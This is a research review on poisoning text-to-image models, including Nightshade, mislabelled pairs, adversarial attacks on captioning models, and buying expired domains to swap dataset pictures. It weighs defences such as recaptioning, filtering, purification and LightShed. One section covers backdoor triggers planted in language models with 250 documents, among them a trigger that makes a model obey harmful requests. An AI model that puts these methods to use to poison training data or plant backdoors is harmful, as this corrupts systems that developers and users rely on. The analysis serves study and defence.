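They also trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. For each of 25 concepts, they included 500 of the altered pictures that mislead a captioning model, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. By the same reasoning, the clean data had at most about 4,900 pictures per concept on average, so clean pictures may have outnumbered poisoned ones by as much as ten to one.

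| Experiment | Poison per concept | Clean pictures of the concept in the same run | All poison as share of the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs, mislabelled | 500 | 2,260 | 0.05% | 77% |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs, Nightshade | about 45, by the 2% rule | 2,260 | 0.005% | over 90% |
| From scratch, 500,000 pairs, altered pictures | 500 | up to 4,900 | 2.5% | 97% |
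| Update, 100,000 pairs, mislabelled | 750 | about 100 | 0.7% | 85% |
| Update of SDXL, 100,000 pairs, Nightshade | 100 | about 100 | 0.1% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning, 12,500 pairs, mislabelled | 125 | up to 94 | 25% | 85–100% |

Poisoning clearly works when there are at least as many poisoned pictures as clean pictures of the same thing. The claim that it can work when clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones fifty to one is based on a single small model.

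Smaller doses also did damage in fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58% of the time with 25 altered pictures per concept and 82% with 50, compared with 9% for a clean model. But 25 pictures for each of 25 concepts is still 625, or 5% of the data if the total number of pictures stayed the same.

Real updates are probably much larger than these. An update on ten million fresh pairs would contain around 10,000 clean pictures of dogs, and if the 2% rule carries over from training from scratch, 200 Nightshade samples would be enough. A handful of artists could make that many, but their pictures would have to end up in that update. A developer could restore much of the dilution by mixing older clean pictures into every update.

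### Whether the damage lasts

A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data may later train it on clean data. Shan and colleagues tested this by poisoning Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 Nightshade samples and then training it further on random clean image-text pairs from LAION-5B. The attack weakened as the clean data grew, but it still succeeded 84% of the time after 200,000 pairs.

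Only about 200 of those 200,000 clean pairs would show dogs, less than half the number of poisoned pairs. The test therefore shows that a small clean update doesn't repair the model when it isn't aimed at the poisoned word. A developer who knew which word was poisoned could collect thousands of correctly labelled pictures for it, but nobody seems to have published a test of Nightshade against that defence.

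*CleanCLIP* (2023) planted a different kind of poison, called triggers, in CLIP's image encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Only 5,000 photographs, or five per class, were enough to stop the triggers working entirely. However, the resulting classifier got only about 13% of ordinary pictures right, so the fine-tuning may have disrupted much more than the triggers.

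Language models fall somewhere in between. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, slowly weakened this effect. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the earlier training, but they found no clear pattern.

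### Why 250 documents can be enough for a language model

The same paper contains the strongest evidence against dilution. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest standard run used 12 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest used 260 billion. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a secret trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

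One hundred poisoned documents were too few to teach the language models to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

If this held for image generators, 250 mislabelled handbag pictures might be enough at any scale, and the 2% rule would be wrong. The two results probably differ because almost nothing in clean text competes with a secret trigger, whereas every correct "handbag" caption competes with the false ones.

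A fine-tuning experiment in the language-model paper fits this explanation. The researchers trained models to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary instructions in the data from 1,000 to 100,000 made almost no difference, but those instructions had nothing to do with harmful requests. The examples that did compete with the poisoned ones showed the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger, and there were always equal numbers of the two.

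Work on CLIP gives similar results with pictures. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small checkerboard patch on pictures and gave them captions that all described one thing, so that CLIP would learn to group pictures with the patch together. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well whether the clean dataset had 50,000 pairs of pictures and captions or three million.

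With only 75 poisoned examples, the attack stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. So even a trigger without competition can weaken when there are too few poisoned examples. At three million pairs, one of the 75 appeared only about once in every 39 batches, and the model may have partly forgotten the trigger in between. *ToxicTextCLIP* kept the poisoned share fixed while the dataset grew, and the attack's success still rose at first, which is hard to explain if only the share matters.

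CLIP doesn't generate pictures, but indirect evidence suggests that generators also learn from a fairly constant number of examples when nothing contradicts them. Verma and colleagues studied how many pictures of a person or an art style Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate them. They took four sets of 400 people or styles and generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style. The likeness to the training pictures jumped once there were 200 to 600 of them, both in models trained on 2.3 billion pairs and in those trained on 5.85 billion.

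A rare name resembles a trigger, because few other pictures are labelled with it. A few hundred pictures are apparently enough to teach a generator a new word, even among billions of unrelated image-caption pairs. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since Verma and colleagues compared different people and assumed that all were about equally easy to learn. Teaching a model a new name is also a different task from changing the meaning of a word that appears half a million times in its training data.

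*TooBad* (2026) reports that earlier methods of planting triggers in generators failed completely when they poisoned 0.1 to 1% of the data, while its own method succeeded 68% of the time at 0.2% and 93% at 1%. These experiments vary the share of poison but not the amount of clean data, so they can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

On the whole, the reconciliation looks right. The poison's dilution depends heavily on the number of clean pictures of the same thing and only slightly on the size of the entire dataset. However, larger language models learn from fewer examples, which may help explain why more clean text didn't protect them. Larger generators may also learn more from each poisoned picture, but they would learn more from each clean one too, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

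### Getting poison into the training set

All these experiments added the poison directly to the training data, whereas an artist can only post pictures and hope that a developer collects them. Shan and colleagues think it "highly likely" that a large portion of the poisoned pictures artists post will never reach a training set, but nobody appears to have measured how many do.

If the poison's effect depends on its share of the training pictures, a scraper that misses some pictures doesn't necessarily weaken it. When a scraper collects one in ten of all dog pictures, whether treated or not, the poisoned share stays the same. The scraper lowers that share only if it misses artists' pictures more often than other people's, or discards them afterwards.

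The bigger difficulty is that artists draw different things. If each of Nightshade's first 250,000 downloads led to ten treated pictures online, with subjects as varied as LAION's, there would be 2.5 million treated pictures. Only about 2,500 would show dogs, roughly a fifth of the number needed to corrupt "dog". Both the ten pictures per download and the mix of subjects are guesses. To corrupt every word, artists would have to treat 2% of all the training pictures, or 12 million. They would be far more effective if they agreed on a few words to target.

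An attacker can also buy expired domain names to replace pictures in an existing dataset. LAION and similar datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names have since expired, so anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset with about 400 million pairs.

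That is about 40,000 pictures. The buyer can't change the captions, and if 0.1% of them mention dogs, only about 40 pictures would be useful against "dog". By the 2% rule, the attack would need about 8,000. The buyer would have to look for particular sites, such as those of dog breeders who have gone out of business, and pay more per picture.

Carlini and colleagues simulated a similar attack. With a budget of $1,000, they found domains for sale that were linked to suitable captions, and replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset. CLIP, trained on that copy, misidentified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Because the attack targeted one specific picture, there was again almost no clean data to dilute the poison.

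The researchers also bought some of the domains to see who was still downloading the pictures. Across ten datasets, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none. Six of the ten have since adopted checks that detect a changed file.

Few artists will want to buy lapsed domains, but those with their own websites can use the same weakness legitimately. If LAION already lists one of their pictures, they can put a treated version at the same address, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get it. If a developer checks for changed files, the picture drops out of the training set, which many artists would like just as well.

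### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would train a generator from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned pictures, say 500 for "handbag". One series of runs would increase the clean pictures of handbags from a few hundred to several hundred thousand while keeping the total number of training pictures the same. A second series would add unrelated pictures while keeping the number of clean handbag pictures fixed. A made-up word that appears only in the poisoned captions would serve as a control, since no clean pictures would be labelled with it.

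Doing this one model at a time on web-scale data would be expensive. Verma and colleagues estimate that a similar search for a single concept, with up to 100,000 pictures, would cost about $10 million. But researchers could test many words in one model. With 500 poisoned pictures for each of 100 words, ranging from very rare to very common, the poison would make up 0.05% of a dataset of 100 million pairs, far below the level at which whole models have failed. MONET, an open collection of 103.8 million pairs, is large enough.

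A smaller version of the experiment could start right away. Shan and colleagues needed eight days on one graphics card to train each of their million-pair models, so 20 such models would take 160 days on one card, or about eight days on 20. This wouldn't match the scale of the web, but it could show whether related and unrelated clean pictures have different effects.

If the 2% rule holds, 500 Nightshade pictures should stop working reliably once a word has more than about 25,000 clean pictures, but if generators behave like the language models, the same 500 should still work when the word has 250,000.

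## Filters and machine-written captions

A developer would normally filter scraped pictures before training on them, and would probably replace their captions too. Sceptics argue that this routine work defeats pictures paired with the wrong captions, even if nobody at the company has thought about poisoning.

The best argument against the effectiveness of mislabelling is that developers can replace the captions using a captioning model, a vision-language model that writes captions for pictures. Given a photograph of a cat with the alt text "handbag", it writes something like "a grey cat asleep on a sofa", and the developer trains on that caption instead. The developer doesn't have to detect the false caption, because accurate captions are replaced too. The attacker's picture then becomes another correctly labelled picture of a cat in the training data. Recaptioning also improves the finished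 generator, so developers have a reason to do it even without the threat of poisoning.

### How common recaptioning is

Wu and colleagues read the documentation of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. They found nothing concrete about the training data or captions for SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Nine of the other ten openly used pictures from the internet. In 2023 OpenAI was the first to report, in its paper on DALL-E 3, that machine-written captions significantly improved a generator, and every documented model in the survey since then has used them. OpenAI and Google had their own captioning models, and the other developers used public ones.

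Developers have kept up the practice since. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes it as an industry standard. *GPIC* (2026), a dataset of 100 million pictures, uses machine-written captions instead of alt text. *Lens* (2026) uses a pre-training set called Lens-800M, in which a model wrote a detailed caption for each picture.

Some developers also check the new captions. For *LLaDA-Image* (2026), two models wrote captions from the picture alone, and one of them then checked each caption against its picture and removed those that mentioned things not shown. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes using separate programs to read any text in the picture and identify real-world entities such as characters, then checking the caption against the results.

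A plain mislabelled pair has almost no chance of poisoning a model if the developer replaces every original caption with a machine-written one. The experiments in which 500 or 750 such pairs corrupted what a model draws for a word are therefore poor evidence that the attack would work against such a developer.

### Where text from the web still gets in

Some teams keep the original text because captioning models are bad at names. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) divides the training pairs into three groups, with original captions, machine-written captions, and a combination of the two. The Qwen team kept the original captions partly because they contain knowledge that machine-written ones often lack, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters. *Wan-Image* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, also keeps alt text, tags and page titles as one of its three kinds of caption. In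 *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), the captioning model receives the original text and uses it if it is informative, for example to write "Corgi Dog" instead of "dog".

A false caption could return in these ways, but filters will probably catch a crude one. The Qwen team used two relatives of CLIP to remove original captions that didn't match their pictures. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that scores how well each picture matches its web text. Above 0.65, the developers keep the text. Between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioning model writes a new caption with the old text as a hint, and the old text stays in the dataset as an alternative. Below 0.30, the model writes a caption from the picture alone. A picture of a cat captioned "handbag" should score below 0.30.

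False names are harder to catch. A matching model can easily distinguish a cat from a handbag, but it may be unable to identify which of two obscure illustrators made a drawing. An illustrator who put their own name on pictures in a completely different style might get past these filters, since developers keep the web text for names their models can't recognise. None of these papers tests this.

If a developer ignores web text altogether, a little-known artist's name may never reach the training data, so users can't copy the style by typing the name. Many artists would prefer that to poisoning the model. Famous names may still reach the data through machine-written captions. *Lens*, for example, instructs its captioning model to name well-known landmarks, celebrities and characters.

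### Filters against Nightshade

Disguised poison is designed to get past these defences. Shan and colleagues tested several filters on 300 Nightshade samples per concept, for both the model trained from scratch and the updated SDXL. They assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the model it used to compute the perturbations.

| Filter | Type of poison | Poison caught | Clean data lost | Fall in attack success |
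|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between picture and caption | Mislabelled pairs | 89% | 10% | not given |
| Match between picture and caption | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 4 points |
| High training error | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 5 points |
| Unusual effect on the model's weights | Nightshade | under 32% | 10% | not given |

The matching filter works like the CLIP filter that LAION used. It catches most mislabelled pairs, which fits the remark in *The Alignment Illusion* that the mismatch makes such pairs more likely to be detected and filtered. Of 300 mislabelled pairs, it would leave only about 33, far fewer than any of the plain mislabelling experiments needed to corrupt a word.

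Nightshade pictures can pass a matching model for the same reason they look right to people. Shan and colleagues suggest that matching models such as CLIP capture the general content of a picture, whereas a generator's image encoder has to preserve the detail needed to reconstruct it. A perturbation can change that detail with little effect on CLIP's features. It does leave some trace in them, though, since the filter caught Nightshade pictures nearly five times as often as clean ones.

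The training-error filter detects large errors, which are part of the reason poisoned pictures change the model so much. But many clean web pictures cause large errors too. Some are junk, while others are unusual pictures that the model can learn the most from.

They also considered watching for a sudden rise in the number of captions that mention a word, but these counts vary too much between samples. When the researchers drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned pictures raised the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the concepts they attacked. A threshold low enough to detect the poison would also flag many words that had not been poisoned.

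#### How much these tests prove

The paper also gives each filter's precision, the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned. The matching filter had a precision of 91% on mislabelled pairs and 63% on Nightshade, and the training-error filter had 73%. These figures are a poor guide to real use. Together with the other numbers, they imply that between a quarter and a half of the test data was poisoned. If 300 mislabelled pairs were hidden among a million clean ones, the matching filter would flag 267 of them along with 100,000 clean pairs, a precision of about 0.3%.

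But a developer may not care about precision. LAION's original filter discarded around 90% of its candidates, and MONET kept one in 45 of LAION's English pairs. Losing another 10% is minor by comparison. A developer with pictures to spare could also use a stricter threshold and catch more of the poison, but Shan and colleagues report these results only for a loss of 10%.

The small falls in attack success are also misleading because the researchers started with 300 samples, when 200 were already enough for a success rate above 84%. Removing 47% left 159, which was still plenty. The same filter would matter much more to an attacker with only just enough poison, because it nearly doubles the number of pictures needed. That is a serious burden in a large training set, where "dog" might take 12,000 Nightshade samples instead of 200.

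Nightshade's makers also ran these tests themselves, mostly with general-purpose filters. LightShed, a detector built specifically for Nightshade, does far better than those filters, so it isn't true in general that Nightshade can't be filtered.

### Why a better captioning model doesn't stop Nightshade

Shan and colleagues also used BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, to write new captions for every picture in the poisoned datasets. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 points.

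BLIP is now very old, but replacing it with a more accurate captioning model would not stop the attack. Given a disguised picture of a handbag, BLIP generally wrote "handbag" or something related, which is the caption the attacker wants, and a more accurate model would write it more reliably. The damage comes from the generator's own image encoder.

Recaptioning would help only if the captioning model made the same mistake as the encoder. It would then write "cat", which would match the features the generator learns from, and the pair would be harmless. Shan and colleagues say that the defence depends on the captioning model extracting the right text from poisoned pictures. Here, the right text is the caption that matches those features.

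Newer captions could still weaken Nightshade because they are longer. Nightshade works best when the caption is almost entirely about one word. The *Lens* captions can run to almost 500 words and cover the colours, textures, positions and background. With such a caption, some of the cat's features might attach to "leather", "table" or "window light" instead of "handbag". But 90% of the captions in *GPIC* are short or medium, and *Nucleus-Image* uses three lengths, so short captions are still common. Shan and colleagues' recaptioning test doesn't show whether longer captions weaken Nightshade, because it used only BLIP.

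### Making the captioning model write the false caption

Wu and colleagues attacked the captioning model. In their attack, which they call adversarial mislabelling, an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that the captioning model describes a handbag. The picture still looks like a cat to people, and its features still resemble a cat's to the generator. The developer's own software then supplies the false caption, producing an ordinary mislabelled pair.

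The method resembles Nightshade's but targets a different encoder, the one a captioning model uses to turn a picture into features for a language model to describe. The attacker changes the pixels of the cat picture until its features are close to those of a real picture of a handbag. Wu and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 out of 255.

The researchers tried this on three public captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with 25 pairs of concepts from each of two picture collections. They counted an attempt as successful only if the caption named the false concept, left out the real one and, according to CLIP, matched a picture of the false concept better than the original picture. By this fairly strict test, the models miscaptioned 71 to 73% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89 to 93% of pictures from a collection of high-resolution photographs. Many LAION pictures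 show a single object against an empty background, and the researchers think the attack worked better on the photographs because they contain more detail in which to hide the changes.

The false captions were fluent and about as long as normal ones. Prompting the captioning model to give more detail or to describe only what was visible made almost no difference.

The miscaptioned pictures poisoned generators as well as plain mislabelled pairs did, or slightly better. With 125 per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the attacked concept 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX 99%. (Even with 25, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 58% of the time.) These were generous doses, as they had been for the plain pairs. The researchers also used only pictures that had fooled the captioning model. At the success rates above, an attacker who couldn't check which pictures fooled the model would have to post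 about 135 to 175 to get 125 that worked.

A picture that fools the captioning model is still only a mislabelled pair, so clean data should dilute it much as it dilutes other mislabelled pairs. An attacker who gets past recaptioning this way would still need more pictures than Nightshade does.

It also suits artists less well than Nightshade does because, as with plain mislabelling, an illustrator's altered handbag drawings can corrupt "cat" but not "handbag". Wu and colleagues still plan to release a version for artists, called Hemlock, to further deter training without permission.

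### What the defences cost

Developers can counter the basic attack with little effort. They can compress, blur or add noise to a copy of each picture and give the copy to the captioning model. They then train the generator on the original picture with that caption, so the training pictures lose no quality.

Wu and colleagues tested this on CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the four concept pairs on which their attack had worked best. They also tried an adapted attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to survive it.

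| Treatment before captioning | Miscaptioned, basic attack | Miscaptioned, adapted attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression, which almost any image program can do, stopped the basic attack completely but was almost useless against the adapted one. Blur worked best against the adapted attack, cutting the share of miscaptioned pictures to less than half. The poisoning figures for that attack are still high because clean data is so scarce that a modest number of successes is enough.

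They saw the same pattern with filters. Set to discard 5% of the clean data, a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures removed all of the basic attack's pairs, as expected when a picture of a cat is captioned "handbag". It removed only 6% of the adapted attack's pairs, hardly better than discarding pictures at random. Against the basic attack, a filter for ugly or low-quality pictures caught 6% of the pairs, one for badly written captions caught 1%, and one for high training error caught 45%.

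The adapted attack assumes that the attacker knows the developer's defences, including their settings. Researchers commonly make this assumption because a defence that works only while it stays secret is fragile. But it is hard for artists to meet, because they have to post their pictures first, and the developer can choose the treatment, the filter and the captioning model years later. A developer can also combine several treatments, or crop and shrink the pictures before captioning, as Zeng and colleagues do to keep captions from describing objects that are later cropped out. Wu and colleagues did not test cropping or shrinking.

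#### Purification

A stronger defence is diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. This reduced the share of pictures miscaptioned under the adapted attack to 1.7%.

Purification also blurred or altered so much of the real content that captions for clean pictures got worse. Their average CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers usually discard pairs scoring below 0.2, which would remove more than 25% of the training data. A generator trained on 12,500 clean pictures with these captions left out the birds when asked for two small birds on the rocks, and added an extra person to a scene of two people talking at a table.

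It was also slow. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX, a graphics card now several generations old. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take about 140 years on one card, or seven weeks on a thousand.

Some of this loss seems avoidable. Wu and colleagues used an off-the-shelf purifier with its default settings, and a better one might do less harm to the captions. A developer could also use the purified copy only as a check, by captioning both versions and dropping the picture if the captions name different things, such as "cat" and "handbag". This would keep the good captions but take just as much computing. The 25% loss is therefore a fair measure of the defence they tested, but other ways of using purification could lose less.

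#### Several captioning models

Nvidia's generator SANA has several captioning models describe each picture, then picks one caption at random, favouring those that match the picture better. Wu and colleagues imitated this with their three models. When the choice was as random as possible, the share of pictures with a false caption fell to 38%, but poisoning still succeeded 60% of the time. When the system always chose the best match, the share rose to 99%, because the adapted attack had also inflated the false caption's match score.

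### Captioning models that attackers can't inspect

All of these attacks need access to the captioning model's encoder. Perturbations computed for one model worked on another less than 1% of the time. This is a serious limitation because a developer can easily switch to a newer captioning model.

Wu and colleagues then computed perturbations against eight public image encoders at once. These perturbations, computed without using LLaVA or BLIP-3, fooled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%. They fooled CogVLM only 19% of the time, probably because CogVLM's encoder is newer and its training differed more from that of the eight.

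The attack also worked on commercial services. Microsoft's captioning service miscaptioned 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the miscaptioned pictures, poisoning succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's and 73% with Google's. An attacker could select pictures the same way, because anyone can pay to use the services. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand captions and five queries per picture, finding 125 pictures that work would cost about $2.

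This version was hard to stop even though nobody had adapted it to any defence. After JPEG compression it still succeeded 77% of the time, and the matching filter caught only 13% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how they searched for the perturbation. The filter result may have a simpler explanation, because the eight encoders included OpenAI's CLIP models and the filter was a CLIP score. A developer who filters with a less closely related model might catch more.

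The researchers told both companies about their work, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact. That reply is understandable from a company that sells captions, because the harm falls on whoever trains a generator with them.

### Whether newer captioning models resist

LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM date from 2023 and 2024, while developers in 2026 mostly name versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6 as their captioning models. The closest recent evidence is *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), in which Zini, Addad and Kapusta attacked four small public models, including Qwen2.5-VL, a direct predecessor of the current Qwen captioning models. For each of 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, they tried to make each model describe the first picture as if it were the second. Another language model judged whether the two descriptions meant the same thing.

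| Model | Chosen false description | Any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2% | 93–97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9–25% | 94–98% |
| FastVLM | 26–30% | 99–100% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 | 41–47% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover three limits on how far a pixel value could change. The tightest limit was about 13 out of 255, close to the one Wu and colleagues used. At that limit, only 9% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL produced the chosen description.

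That is far below the 71 to 93% of the year before, but it doesn't show that captioning models have become robust. Wu and colleagues chose common concepts and pictures that showed them clearly, while Zini and colleagues paired pictures at random, so a picture of a dog in a meadow might have to be taken for a bedside lamp. The two groups also defined success differently. The large gap between Phi and Granite suggests that a model's design matters more than its age.

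The column on chosen descriptions matters most for poisoning. An attack that only makes captions wrong produces scattered errors, and Chen and colleagues found that generators tolerate a small share of those well. Such an attack could suit an artist who only wants their own pictures to be poor training material, but the generator would still train on the artist's brushwork, whatever the caption said about the subject.

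*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports a stronger result, producing chosen captions 94 to 96% of the time by changing about 1.2% of the picture. The same altered patches work on any picture, so nobody has to compute a new perturbation for each one. But the target was BLIP, the old model from the Nightshade test, and the attack needs full access to it. A developer who knows about the patches should also be able to search for them easily, because they are identical in every picture.

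None of these experiments covers Qwen3-VL or Qwen3.6, so it is unclear how well the current captioning models resist. Attackers have a reason to find out because these models are popular. *GPIC*, *LLaDA2.0-Uni* and Zeng and colleagues all used versions of Qwen3-VL, and one perturbation might affect several generators if those versions have similar encoders. The small and large versions of Qwen2.5-VL share an encoder, according to Zini and colleagues. A second check on the captions helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. In *LLaDA-Image*, one of the two models that write the captions also checks them, so it could well miss errors caused by a picture that has already fooled it.

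## Can the perturbations be removed?

Glaze and Nightshade work by changing pixels, so anyone who can undo the changes can train on a picture as if the artist had never treated it. Some security researchers expect that someone will always find a way to do this, and argue that the tools give artists a false sense of security.

In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) divides security flaws into those that developers can patch and those that nobody can. The owner of a faulty website can fix the one copy that everyone uses. But if someone breaks a widely used cipher, anyone who has already downloaded encrypted files can read them, and switching to a better cipher doesn't protect those files. Carlini puts Glaze in the second group, because a scraper can download an artist's pictures now, wait weeks or months for someone to publish a way around the protection, and then train on the old copies. The protection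 therefore has to withstand every method that anyone invents later.

Glaze's developers reply that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful without any guarantee about the future, and that artists will update the program and treat their pictures again. The comparison works for pictures an artist hasn't posted yet, but it is weaker for those already online. Updating a virus scanner protects the same computer from then on, while updating Glaze can't change copies that other people have already saved. According to the University of Cambridge, artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by June 2025, so there may be a great many such copies.

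Carlini's argument applies less strongly to Nightshade than to Glaze. Glaze has to protect a picture for as long as anyone might want to copy the artist's style, but Nightshade succeeds if a developer trains on the picture before learning how to clean it. Its makers never expected it to stay effective for long.

### Ordinary picture processing against Glaze

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work was probably rare in Stable Diffusion's training data. They treated 18 pictures by each artist with the tools, processed the pictures to weaken the perturbations, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results.

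Researchers tried four kinds of processing to remove the perturbations. The simplest added a little random noise. The second, DiffPure, was a form of diffusion purification. The third, "noisy upscaling", added noise and then ran the picture through a program that enlarges pictures and fills in missing detail. The fourth was more complicated and needed access to the inside of a model, but had no significant advantage.

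Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared two generated pictures at a time, one from a model trained on the processed pictures and one from a model trained on the same artist's untreated work. Five raters judged each pair, with ten prompts per artist, and the researchers averaged the results for style and for quality. The success rate is how often raters preferred the picture from the model trained on processed work. A rate of 50% would mean the protection no longer made any difference, and a rate near zero would mean it still worked.

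Noisy upscaling did best, with a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It needed only programs that already existed when the tools came out.

It also worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This answers an objection that Glaze's makers raised to IMPRESS, an earlier purification method. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported that IMPRESS had little effect for artists whose work the base model had not already learned well.

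Hönig and colleagues say that their best methods produce copies indistinguishable, on average, from copies of unprotected art. However, raters slightly preferred the copies of unprotected art, choosing the copies of protected art 42 or 43% of the time. The claim fits the results better when the researchers take the best of the four methods for each prompt, but this compares the best of four pictures with a single picture from the unprotected side. If all five pictures were equally good on average, and their quality varied independently, the best of four would beat the fifth about 80% of the time, so a tie on this measure does not show that the protection has gone completely. The results for noisy upscaling alone are more convincing, and they show the copyist at only a small disadvantage.

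Glaze also did poorly when nobody tried to get around it. With ordinary fine-tuning on treated pictures, raters preferred 30% of the resulting copies to copies made from untreated work. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a figure of at most 10%, since Glaze's raters accepted about 6% of the copies of treated work and rejected about 4% of the copies of untreated work. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning script, which artists cannot control. Some of it may also come from the raters, who were artists in the Glaze study but mostly were not in this one.

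Protection varied widely between artists. It seemed strongest for artists whose style the model copied badly even from untreated work, so some of the apparent protection was just the model's failure to copy those styles. Artists cannot check this before posting.

### What counts as a successful copy

Glaze's developers tested noisy upscaling and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said that it often damages the picture. The added noise forces the upscaler to replace many of the artist's pixels with guesses, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the style. In their tests, faces, textured art and high-contrast art suffered most, while smooth, flat styles such as anime and cartoons were easier to copy. After the attackers shared their code, the developers added a note that it produced better pictures than their own version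 of the method.

The two sides also define success differently. In Glaze's original study, artists judged whether the protection had worked. Hönig and colleagues asked which of two copies was better, so two copies that failed equally to capture the style would score 50%. In many of the cases where all five raters had preferred the unprotected copy, the researchers found that neither copy matched the artist well.

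Artists can notice flaws that customers miss. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists as raters, but most of those they asked were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses. A few said the methods had copied their style. If the worry is losing commissions, buyers' opinions probably matter more than artists' opinions.

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication, and Glaze 2.1 came out in response. Its makers describe the changes as "short term tweaks" to version 2.0 and illustrate them with a photograph, a highly textured work and one with smooth areas of colour. These few examples can't show how often the new version works. Hönig and colleagues had found that version 2.0 and an updated Mist did not stop their methods.

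### Learning the perturbation and subtracting it

LightShed removes perturbations in a more targeted way. Anyone can run Glaze or Nightshade on their own pictures, so Foerster and colleagues could make as many pairs of treated and untreated pictures as they needed. They trained a network on these pairs to identify the perturbation. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster says that the perturbation looks different in every picture, "but it's still the same process that is applied".

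*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes how it works. The network ignores what the picture shows and outputs $\hat\delta$, its estimate of the perturbation. The program measures the entropy of this estimate, roughly how much varied detail it contains. For an untreated picture there should be very little. Above a threshold, the program flags the picture as treated and subtracts the estimate:

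$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

The method also works on pictures treated with more than one tool or moderately processed afterwards. Foerster and colleagues report that a single network can recognise perturbations from several tools, including Glaze.

The filters that Nightshade's makers tested caught less than half of its pictures. LightShed's detection rate was 99.98%, with no false alarms in the test. By the 2% rule, corrupting "dog" in a model trained on LAION-Aesthetic would take about 12,000 Nightshade pictures. At that rate, LightShed would miss only two or three of them, and artists would have to post about 60 million to get 12,000 past it.

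That calculation assumes that pictures on the web are as easy to recognise as those in the test. A new version of Nightshade might also escape detection for a while, but once its makers release it to artists, anyone can use it to make new examples and retrain the detector.

The 99.98% is a detection rate, and doesn't measure how well a model learns from the cleaned pictures. Removing a perturbation is harder than detecting it, because the network has to estimate its value at every pixel. The estimate doesn't need to be perfect, though, since a weak remnant may shift the features too little for the model to learn anything false.

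### Finding a treated picture can help the artist

A developer who detects a treated picture can leave it out of the training data, and a company with billions of other pictures has little reason to remove the perturbation instead. Many artists want their pictures left out, so for them the perturbation works as a request not to use the picture.

Nightshade is also meant to damage models that train without permission, but a developer can prevent that damage by detecting the poisoned pictures, without having to remove the perturbations. If the developer discards the poisoned pictures of handbags and trains on the others, the treated pictures stay out of the model, but it still learns what a handbag looks like.

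A copyist who wants a particular artist's style has to train on that artist's pictures. If all of them are treated, detecting the perturbation doesn't help, and the copyist has to remove it. If only some are treated, a good detector lets the copyist pick out the untreated pictures and train on those. In the original Glaze study, an automatic detector found only about half of the treated pictures. Detectors have since improved, so artists who treated only some of their pictures now have less protection than that study suggested.

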